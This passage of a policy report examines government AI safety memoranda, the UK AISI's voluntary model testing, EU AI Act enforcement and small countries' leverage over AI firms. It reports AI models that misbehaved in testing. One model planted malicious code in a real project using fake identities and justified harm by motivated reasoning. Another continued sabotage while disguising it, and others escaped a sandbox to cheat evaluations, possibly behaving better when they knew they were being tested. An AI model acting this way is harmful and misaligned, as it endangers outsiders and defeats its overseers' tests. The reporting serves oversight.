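| South Korea–Anthropic, June 2026 | Red-team evaluations of AI agents; misuse risks in Korean | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Singapore–OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI applications for public services | Not mentioned |
| Rwanda–Anthropic, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Tools, training and credits for government developers | Ends after three years; no fixed numerical targets |

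The only agreement with a publication term is the research agreement that AISI and Google DeepMind signed alongside the broader British memorandum, after two years of working together. It provides for shared data and joint publications, starting with research on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Joint publication is good for science, but it does not give AISI the right to publish a critical finding if the company objects.

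### What the agreements have produced

The clearest result so far is an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website, which Anthropic says DSIT chose it to help build. The assistant would begin by helping people find work and training. Anthropic calls it "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. By the company's own account, the memorandum led to months of joint work with the department that later selected it. A clause about future procurement does not remove that advantage, though the selection doesn't show that DSIT favoured Anthropic.

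Britain's memorandum with OpenAI led to less, at least in its first months. *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (UKTN, 2026) reports that DSIT, responding to a freedom-of-information request, confirmed it had "not undertaken any trials" under the agreement. The request came from an AI consultancy, which may have an interest in showing that government is slow. DSIT's answer also covers only the department's own trials, not what OpenAI shared with AISI.

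Safety results caused by a memorandum are harder to find. AISI was already working with Anthropic when Britain signed in February 2025, and the memorandum refers to continuing that research. It did not stop Anthropic from withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026 at the White House's request, and Britain had no agreed notice period to invoke. The promise of priority access to Google DeepMind's models may have failed in the same weeks if, as reported, the permission Washington restored covered those models.

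Australia's memorandum did not bring priority access either. Anthropic announced the Mythos preview in the same month, and Australian organisations were not in the first group to receive it. They joined later, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The report recommends that Australia negotiate new memoranda in which American companies commit to terms of access, which suggests that the April agreement had not settled those terms.

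It is too early to judge Rwanda's agreement. The New Times reported that the agreement sets no fixed numerical targets and the parties will measure success against Rwanda's own development goals. Those include eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria, so it will be hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of vaccines or mosquito nets.

### Combining safety with investment

A small country that puts everything in one agreement can offer the land, energy or market a company wants in exchange for the testing the country needs. The Australian brief notes that renewable energy attracted Anthropic to the country. Merchant adds that Australia's talks with Washington on a technology deal were part of a package with critical minerals and defence, which suggests that Australia's technology interests alone might not have secured the talks.

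Merchant also makes a case for close ties, because they would make it politically harder to cut off access. The report recommends that Australia make American data-centre projects conditional on commitments about access. In a document in April, Australia welcomed both investment and safety cooperation but made neither conditional on the other.

The main argument against combining them is that the department responsible for safety gains a reason to want the company to succeed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources signed the memorandum, seeks Anthropic's investment, and includes the AI Safety Institute as an internal division. *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), the department's brief for an earlier one-hour meeting with Amodei, put major investments, copyright and a commitment on frontier safety on the same agenda. If the institute later found a serious flaw in Claude, the officials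 deciding how widely to publicise it would work for the department that was trying to attract a data centre. Even if they acted properly, the public would have reason to doubt it.

A broad agreement also makes it easier for both sides to claim success. If the company opens an office and hands out credits but testing makes no progress, the minister can still present the office and credits as a success.

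Japan and South Korea show that companies will sign agreements on safety alone. South Korea's science ministry had a general AI memorandum with OpenAI from October 2025, and its AI Safety Institute then signed a separate one on testing models in high-risk fields, as Digital Today reported. The ministry's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety and cybersecurity, including red-team evaluations of autonomous agents. Anthropic (2026) announced that memorandum together with its new Seoul office, so the company may have been more willing to talk about safety because it wanted to do business in Korea.

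Separate agreements have not clearly secured better testing. The strongest promise of access in the table is in Britain's broad agreement with Google DeepMind, and the published summary of Japan's safety-only agreement with Anthropic offers much less. The skill of Britain's AISI and its two years of earlier work with Google DeepMind probably explain more of that difference than the type of agreement does. A country can get most of the benefits of both approaches by negotiating investment and safety at the same time but signing a separate agreement for each. The safety institute should sign the safety agreement itself, so that it can keep testing if the investment falls through and can criticise a model without risking the investment agreement.

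### Terms a careful drafter would add

The existing memoranda leave out most of what a safety institute would need when something goes wrong. A better agreement would include the following terms.

- **Defined access.** The text should state which models the institute will receive, how long before release, and with what technical help. None of the published texts does this. Google DeepMind's "priority" access comes closest.
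- **A right to publish.** The institute should be able to publish its findings after giving the company, say, 14 days to point out errors and details that would help an attacker. The company should not have a veto. The Australian and British memoranda have no such term.
- **Notice before access ends.** The company should give 30 days' notice and its reasons. If its home government orders it to stop sooner, it should tell the institute as soon as the law allows. The Australian and British texts lack this too.
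- **Incident reports.** The company should name a contact and a deadline for reporting dangerous failures. An agenda that Australian officials prepared for a safety meeting with Anthropic included reporting protocols for a public-safety crisis, but the memorandum has none.
- **An expiry date.** Two years is long enough to learn whether the agreement works. Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind and Rwanda's with Anthropic each last three years. Australia's with Anthropic has no end date, and neither do Britain's with Anthropic and OpenAI.
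- **A named independent reviewer.** An auditor-general or a parliamentary committee could report each year on what each side delivered. None of the published texts names one.
- **No favours.** The text should rule out preference in procurement, grants and regulation, as Australia's does. It should also say that the government will not endorse the company's products.
- **Full publication.** The government should publish the agreement and list any side agreements. Australia and Britain published their memoranda, while Japan and Rwanda released summaries.

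In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, Sofi (2026) points out that Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic is non-binding, but the dependence it creates may be hard to undo because government developers are learning to work with Claude. The article calls for outside review, disclosure, and standard terms on prices and the retirement of old models. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance told Harris that training government programmers on one company's tools risks locking the country in. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, was more positive and thought access to the latest models could help African countries avoid falling further behind. Alayande and Chander could both be right. Terms on price and retirement would let Rwanda keep the benefits at less risk, but these terms belong in a purchase contract, where a court can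 enforce them.

The checklist has the same problem, because a promise of 30 days' notice has no legal effect if the memorandum containing it has none. Governments can use a binding document for the few terms that matter most, and Australia at least considered one for secrecy. On 13 March 2026 an official sent Anthropic a revised memorandum and a "Confidentiality Deed", according to the papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A deed is normally enforceable in court. A safety institute asked to sign one should have its right to publish written into the same deed, because the duty of secrecy would otherwise outweigh any promise of openness that isn't binding.

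## Testing models with the company's consent

Britain's AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, but it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced ones. DSIT (2026) reported in July that AISI had access agreements with the major developers. AISI's record shows how much a government can learn when companies consent to testing, and whether a tester that relies on their goodwill can publish results they won't like.

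### How Britain built the institute

The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement from that month, the technology secretary Peter Kyle argued that Britain could not build an AI industry without reducing the risks. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so ministers can reorganise it without new legislation.

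About 200 people work at AISI, more than 100 of them in technical jobs. A director and a chief research officer lead it as equals. In June 2026 it advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, and DSIT has offered £54,415 for a strategy post. The £240 million that ministers pledged in 2025 came out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

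AISI pays less than private employers, so it has tried to hire as quickly as they do. AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions. The Commission let AISI fill certain kinds of post without open competition if candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews and AISI reported each appointment. The Commission publishes the more senior appointments, and its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing on a 24-month temporary appointment. Short appointments bring experts in quickly, but those experts can leave just as they have learned how to work with the companies.

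AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for testing models. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, the code that runs the model on them, and a rule for scoring the results. Several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Two countries that run the same Inspect test can compare results directly.

### The steps of a voluntary test

The company decides which model to offer and when, but the tester should decide what to look for, because a company may not think of every danger or may prefer not to look. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the model did not sabotage research tasks that it started from scratch. But when AISI placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models and often disguised what it was doing, according to the Institute for Security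 and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. If AISI had agreed to run only the first kind of test, it would have missed this behavior.

The company also controls what kind of access testers get. Public versions of frontier models have filters that block dangerous requests, and AISI can have these switched off for its cyber tests. In its later work on Mythos 5, AISI could also read the models' full written reasoning. A tester that has only the public version can learn how well the filters work, but not what the model could do if someone got past them. Without the reasoning, a tester may see that a model misbehaved but not know why.

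The two sides have to agree how long access lasts. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, eight weeks to review four incidents in other cyber tests of Anthropic's models, with an extension if both sides agreed. A tester that accepts only a few days has to drop its longest tests. The computing budget matters too. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

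Both sides have a say over security, because the company wants to protect its model and the records of what the model did, and the tester is responsible for its own laboratory. After an incident in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. This is a reasonable compromise, but if a company lets very few people read the complete records, hardly anyone can check the tester's conclusions.

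The tester should have full control over running the tests. If the company's engineers choose the prompts or score the answers, the government is in effect reading the company's own evaluation. AISI uses its own machines and software, so it is also responsible when a test goes wrong.

AISI then tells the company what it found, and the company decides whether to fix the problems and whether to delay the release. AISI can't block a release, but it can warn ministers. A tester that agrees to report only to the company can't warn them, so its government may learn of a danger from the news.

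Publication is the hardest step to settle, because none of Britain's published memoranda with AI companies gives AISI a right to publish. AISI has still published critical work on unreleased models. For example, it tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, for signs that they would misbehave when they had the chance, and reported the results. But a tester that lets the company approve each report can publish only what the company will tolerate. The job advertisement for AISI's director describes the balance it must strike as "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust".

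### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. To test the limits of what the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, as it usually did at the time.

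On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and had invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm.

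A week later, AISI published its *Incident Report*, which named both models and acknowledged the institute's own mistakes. AISI had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Faulty instructions in some runs had led the model to treat the task as impossible without going out of bounds. AISI had also never told the models to leave outsiders alone. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring.

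The October findings were worse for Anthropic. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They stopped the model just before its attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let it continue. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked every time. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 pieces of information, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

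The researchers attributed this behavior to "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly convinces itself that its plan is acceptable. Mythos 5 often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would cause harm.

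Anthropic responded cautiously at first, saying in August that it was investigating and that the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It then shared findings with AISI and published its own analysis on the same day as AISI's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual safeguards. But Anthropic also called the model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

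The two organisations disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought awareness might explain part of the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5. If they are right, good laboratory results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

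### Can a tester that relies on goodwill speak freely?

The July case shows that a tester without legal powers can quickly publish unwelcome results. But publishing was unusually easy in this case. The model had targeted members of the public, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had helped remove what the model left behind. AISI also had to explain its own failure, so silence would have been hard to defend. No launch was at stake either, because Anthropic's selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for about a month.

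Publishing a serious finding about an unreleased model a week before launch would be harder. The sabotage results for Mythos Preview were closer to that case, because the model was not yet on general release. Anthropic does not seem to have punished AISI for them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been among "only a handful" of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release.

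Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI about five weeks after the agency's August report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had given no reason and had not linked the decision to the July findings. The White House request, which became public later that month, is a better explanation than revenge. Anthropic also kept working with AISI on the October investigation, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to suppress the findings.

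The events of September showed that the tester is expendable, which supports Dacombe's criticism of access by goodwill. It is much harder to prove that relying on goodwill makes a tester too cautious, because outsiders can't see the findings it softened or left out. AISI wrote in August that readers should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", which could be a sign of deference or just good science. It was blunter in its October report, where it advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. That advice makes it harder for companies to dismiss awkward results.

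The government replies that cooperation works. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cooperation let AISI and the companies share information, and that AISI's tests had found many vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain had no law that would have given the government the same knowledge, and if it had waited for one, it would have known much less about the models of 2024 and 2025.

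Even with Anthropic's goodwill, AISI did not get everything it needed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Checking this would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they left the question out of their investigation. A government that wants to know why a model is dangerous, and not only that it is, will need to ask for training records as well as the model.

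### The debate over the institute's future

By October 2026, people in Westminster were asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Parliament could reform the institute by putting it on a statutory footing, meaning that an act would define it and its duties. This could involve two quite different changes.

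Parliament could make AISI independent of its department and require it to publish its findings. This would mainly protect AISI from British ministers, who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Parliament could also give AISI the power to demand models and records from reluctant companies. Neither change would bind the White House, which could still forbid an American company to share a model even if British law required it.

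Legal powers could also make companies more guarded. Anthropic and AISI compared findings and transcripts as research partners, and Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against this if AISI could fine the company. A duty to publish seems less likely to have this effect than a power to punish, so Parliament could start with the duty.

The government has shown little sign of wanting either. In May, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan listed three parts of its approach to responsible AI: AISI's expertise, a private industry that checks AI systems, and regulation "at the point of use". Under that approach, a hospital regulator would set rules for AI in hospitals, but developers would not have to show AISI a new model before releasing it.

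In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should rely less on early access to models. Washington restored that access after 17 days, but they say AISI can no longer take it for granted. They suggest that AISI help set standards for British companies that test AI, especially in critical infrastructure. They also want it to do more research on verification technology and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could be an honest broker on these technical questions because Britain is not an AI superpower.

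A wider role would give AISI something to offer if a company or the White House cut off its access to models, but it would require the same engineers as AISI's current work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them, and say that AISI should not become a research funder, though it has already awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. The larger problem is that AISI's advice on standards is valuable partly because its staff have seen the newest models, so the advice would become less valuable if AISI lost early access for years.

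### What a smaller country can do without early access

Most countries will never get the access Britain has, but they can test most models as soon as the public can use them. An official with an ordinary paid account can find out what a model will do for local users with its filters on. For a health ministry choosing a chatbot, this is more useful than knowing what the model could do without filters.

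Open-weight models allow much deeper tests, because a small team can remove a model's safeguards and keep its copy for as long as it likes. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By testing open models, a country can therefore learn roughly what frontier models could do several months ago, and what criminals can now run on their own computers. When a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking skill, officials should assume they have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with similar skill.

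Local languages are another good subject for a small team, because foreign testers are unlikely to cover them well. South Korea's memorandum with Anthropic includes misuse risks in Korean. A country without a memorandum can compare how often a model refuses harmful requests in English and in the local language. Suppose native speakers translate 200 harmful English requests, and the model refuses 190 of the English versions but only 150 of the local ones. The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team could show the company which requests the model failed to refuse.

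Tests of local uses need even less expertise in AI. A tax office could collect 300 real questions from the past year, remove the personal details, and have experienced staff write the correct answers. It could then test a model on these questions before buying it, and again whenever the supplier changed it. A foreign institute probably wouldn't know the country's tax rules well enough to do this.

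Small budgets are a problem mainly when the danger is rare. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). At that rate, a team that could afford only five runs would have about a 31% chance (0.79⁵) of seeing nothing wrong. This assumes the runs are independent, which was not quite true in July, when one agent left messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. Even 100 clean runs would not rule out a failure rate of about 3%. A small team will usually learn more from repeating a few important tests many times than from running many tests once each, and it should publish the number of runs with every result.

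## Requiring information and access by law

Britain cannot compel a company to let AISI test its model. The EU has had that power since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became enforceable against the makers of general-purpose AI models. A company that offers such a model in the EU must now answer the European Commission's questions or risk a fine, wherever it is based.

### The Commission's powers, from mildest to most severe

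Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control among these risks. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

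The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties using the powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand the documents the Act requires, and anything else necessary to judge compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
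| Evaluation | 92 | Demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it | Consultation with the AI Board of member states, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Required changes | 93 | Tell the company to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit a model's availability or take it off the market | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
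| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, preliminary findings and a hearing |

The Commission doesn't have to use the powers in this order. It can fine a company simply for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. It can also end a case without a fine by making a company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding.

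The two maximum fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for larger companies. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) points out that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to those refusals too. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

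According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a separate European Commission regulation on how evaluations work took effect on 10 August. It covers the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information. The law firm CMS says the draft would have let the Commission demand a model's weights (its trained parameters) and access to the computers that host it.

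These powers give the Commission more access to a company than AISI has. The Commission could demand the training information that AISI lacked in its October investigation of Mythos 5, if it needed that information to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the Act.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had first used the powers that week.

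Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests had gone to some makers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the companies. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitored a model's use after release, how much access they gave outside testers, and what they did with the testers' advice. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules.

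Later requests concerned two sets of incidents from the summer, separate from AISI's own. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They did it to cheat on their evaluation, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

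The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had never before publicly linked a recall to specific incidents.

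By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

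In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly ordered an evaluation or fined anyone under these powers. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases within months under an earlier EU law on online platforms but issued no fines in the first year.

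The AI Office may not have enough staff to use its stronger powers often. Stan put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people when enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had put the AI safety unit at more than 40, out of over 140 at the AI Office. The figures may come from different dates or ways of counting. On either count, AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

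A small team can send questions to every frontier company, but checking the answers takes far more work. An open letter that Uuk describes warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 and can bring in outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

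### Whether the law covers a company's own tests

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both sets occurred during testing. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. According to gdpr.blog.hu (2024), the introduction to the Act also says that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. The definition itself contains a similar exclusion, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* shows. On this reading, the Act does not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory.

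Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's thinking made the opposite argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The introduction to the Act gives this view some support, because it says makers of systemic-risk models should take appropriate measures throughout a model's life. But the introduction only guides interpretation and creates no duties.

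The answer may depend on whether each model was already on sale. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and an exclusion for research before release would be hard to apply to a product people were already using. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This suggests the company thought the Act might apply, although a cautious company might have notified the EU anyway.

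The dispute also affects early testing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers who favour the narrower reading are right, it may have to wait until a company puts the model on the market. In that case, the EU could examine a model more deeply than AISI can, but later.

A country writing its own law can avoid this argument by stating that the duty to report incidents also covers unreleased models. It could require a company to report whenever any of its models, released or not, gains unauthorised access to a computer in the country.

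### The EU's pursuit of Mythos

The EU spent five months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, and had its new powers for less than six weeks of that time. Much of the early demand came from institutions that wanted to protect their own systems. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states asked for access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and governments used.

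By 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered a cyber model to businesses and governments, along with security briefings from its engineers. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Parliament Magazine that Anthropic might be trying to limit leaks and "bureaucratic drag" by choosing only the best outside testers. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI, which had a proven record. The White House also opposed wider access at the time, so Anthropic may not have been free to agree.

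That month, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. At the end of May, Anthropic offered a place in Project Glasswing but left the conditions and timing open, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The two sides then argued for months about what the access would cover, and the US export order of June interrupted the process. When ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, it could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much more quickly, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according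 to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

There is no public sign that the AI Office got Mythos by using its power under Article 92 of the AI Act to examine models. The Next Web presented ENISA's access to Mythos as one of the first examples of the Act working as designed, and cited Article 55. But that article sets out the companies' duties, and ENISA has only user access.

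Article 92 would have been poorly suited to what the banks wanted, because it gives access for checking a company's compliance or investigating systemic risks, not for finding flaws in a bank's software. In the spring, Anthropic could also have argued that it had not put Mythos on the EU market, since most of the users were American companies.

The new powers probably explain little of the outcome. Anthropic made its offer two months before they began, and the export order accounts for part of the delay. Anthropic may have been more willing to negotiate because enforcement was approaching, and the start of enforcement may have sped up the last few weeks. The Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference. OpenAI faced the same law but shared its models much sooner, which suggests that the companies' own policies and Washington's attitude mattered more.

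The EU is trying to make such access more routine. Techzine reports that the Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If Law was right that Anthropic feared leaks, a secure platform might persuade a reluctant company to give access sooner than a threat of fines would.

### What smaller markets have achieved

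Individual countries have also made foreign AI companies change their behaviour, sometimes with older laws and sometimes with no specific legal power at all.

**Italy and ChatGPT.** At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. The Garante then published conditions for its return, and the service came back about four weeks after the order with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI offered the form across the EU.

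The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a Rome court reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The suspension therefore achieved more than the fine. Italy also had an advantage that most countries lack, because it was enforcing an EU-wide law and other European regulators could have followed its example.

**South Korea and DeepSeek.** In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese company DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app, but existing users could keep using it. DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. It revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April.

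**Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok.** In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Within days X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced limits on editing images of real people. Malaysia restored access later that month, after X added more safeguards. Indonesia restored it conditionally at the start of February, after X described its measures in writing.

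It is hard to tell how much the two blocks contributed, because Grok's image generation was limited to paying users before they began, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week. Some people also got round the blocks with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. But the blocks let both governments withhold access until X explained what it had changed.

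**Canada and OpenAI.** Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police. Canada had no AI law that required a report. After this became public, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed by what they offered. Two days later, the company promised to refer more cases to the police and set up a direct contact with them. It said it would have reported the account under its new rules.

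Canada got this promise without fining or blocking OpenAI, but public anger after the shooting was unusually intense. Because OpenAI has no legal duty to report, Canadian officials also cannot easily check how many dangerous accounts it finds but does not refer.

None of these governments obtained a model for testing or records of how a company had trained one. They won changes to privacy notices, image filters and police referrals, which required fairly little of the companies. These results support Leicht's advice to concentrate on how people use AI within the country, but they do not show that a small country could make a frontier company reveal its training methods.

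### Tools a smaller country can use

**A local legal representative.** A regulator needs someone in the country who is legally required to answer its questions. The AI Act requires most non-EU makers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a model there. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint one too. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so compliance depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

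Appointing a representative is cheap because specialist firms such as Mätzler's serve many companies at once. But a representative who has only a copy of the paperwork cannot explain why a model behaved badly. The law should therefore make the AI company itself responsible for the accuracy of the answers, as Article 91 does even when a lawyer replies for the company.

**Conditions on sale.** A government can set terms that a company must meet before it offers a model to the public or to regulated businesses such as banks. A small country should keep the list short. It could ask for a named contact, prompt reports of serious incidents, a summary of safety tests and notice before a service ends. Companies that comply with the EU's AI Act will already have much of this information, so copying its wording would save them work. Christoph makes a similar point about regulators building on the EU's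 documents.

When a government buys AI for public services, it can put the same terms in the contract and withhold payment if the company breaks them. That may be easier than collecting a fine from a company with no office or bank account in the country.

**Suspension of service.** A regulator can order the company to stop serving local users, or ask app stores and internet providers to block it. Suspension works quickly, but it hurts people who depend on the service. A hospital, for example, may have no replacement ready. South Korea's ban on new downloads did much less damage than a complete shutdown would have.

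A suspension order should state what the company must do to restore the service, and by when. Italy's published conditions gave OpenAI a clear way to return. A block without such conditions can continue after the original problem is fixed. Suspension is nearly useless against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A country should prefer enforcement measures whose effects it could tolerate. If all its ministries rely on one company's model, a threat to suspend that company is not credible. Having a second supplier makes the threat more credible and also protects the ministries.

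### Do legal demands keep products away?

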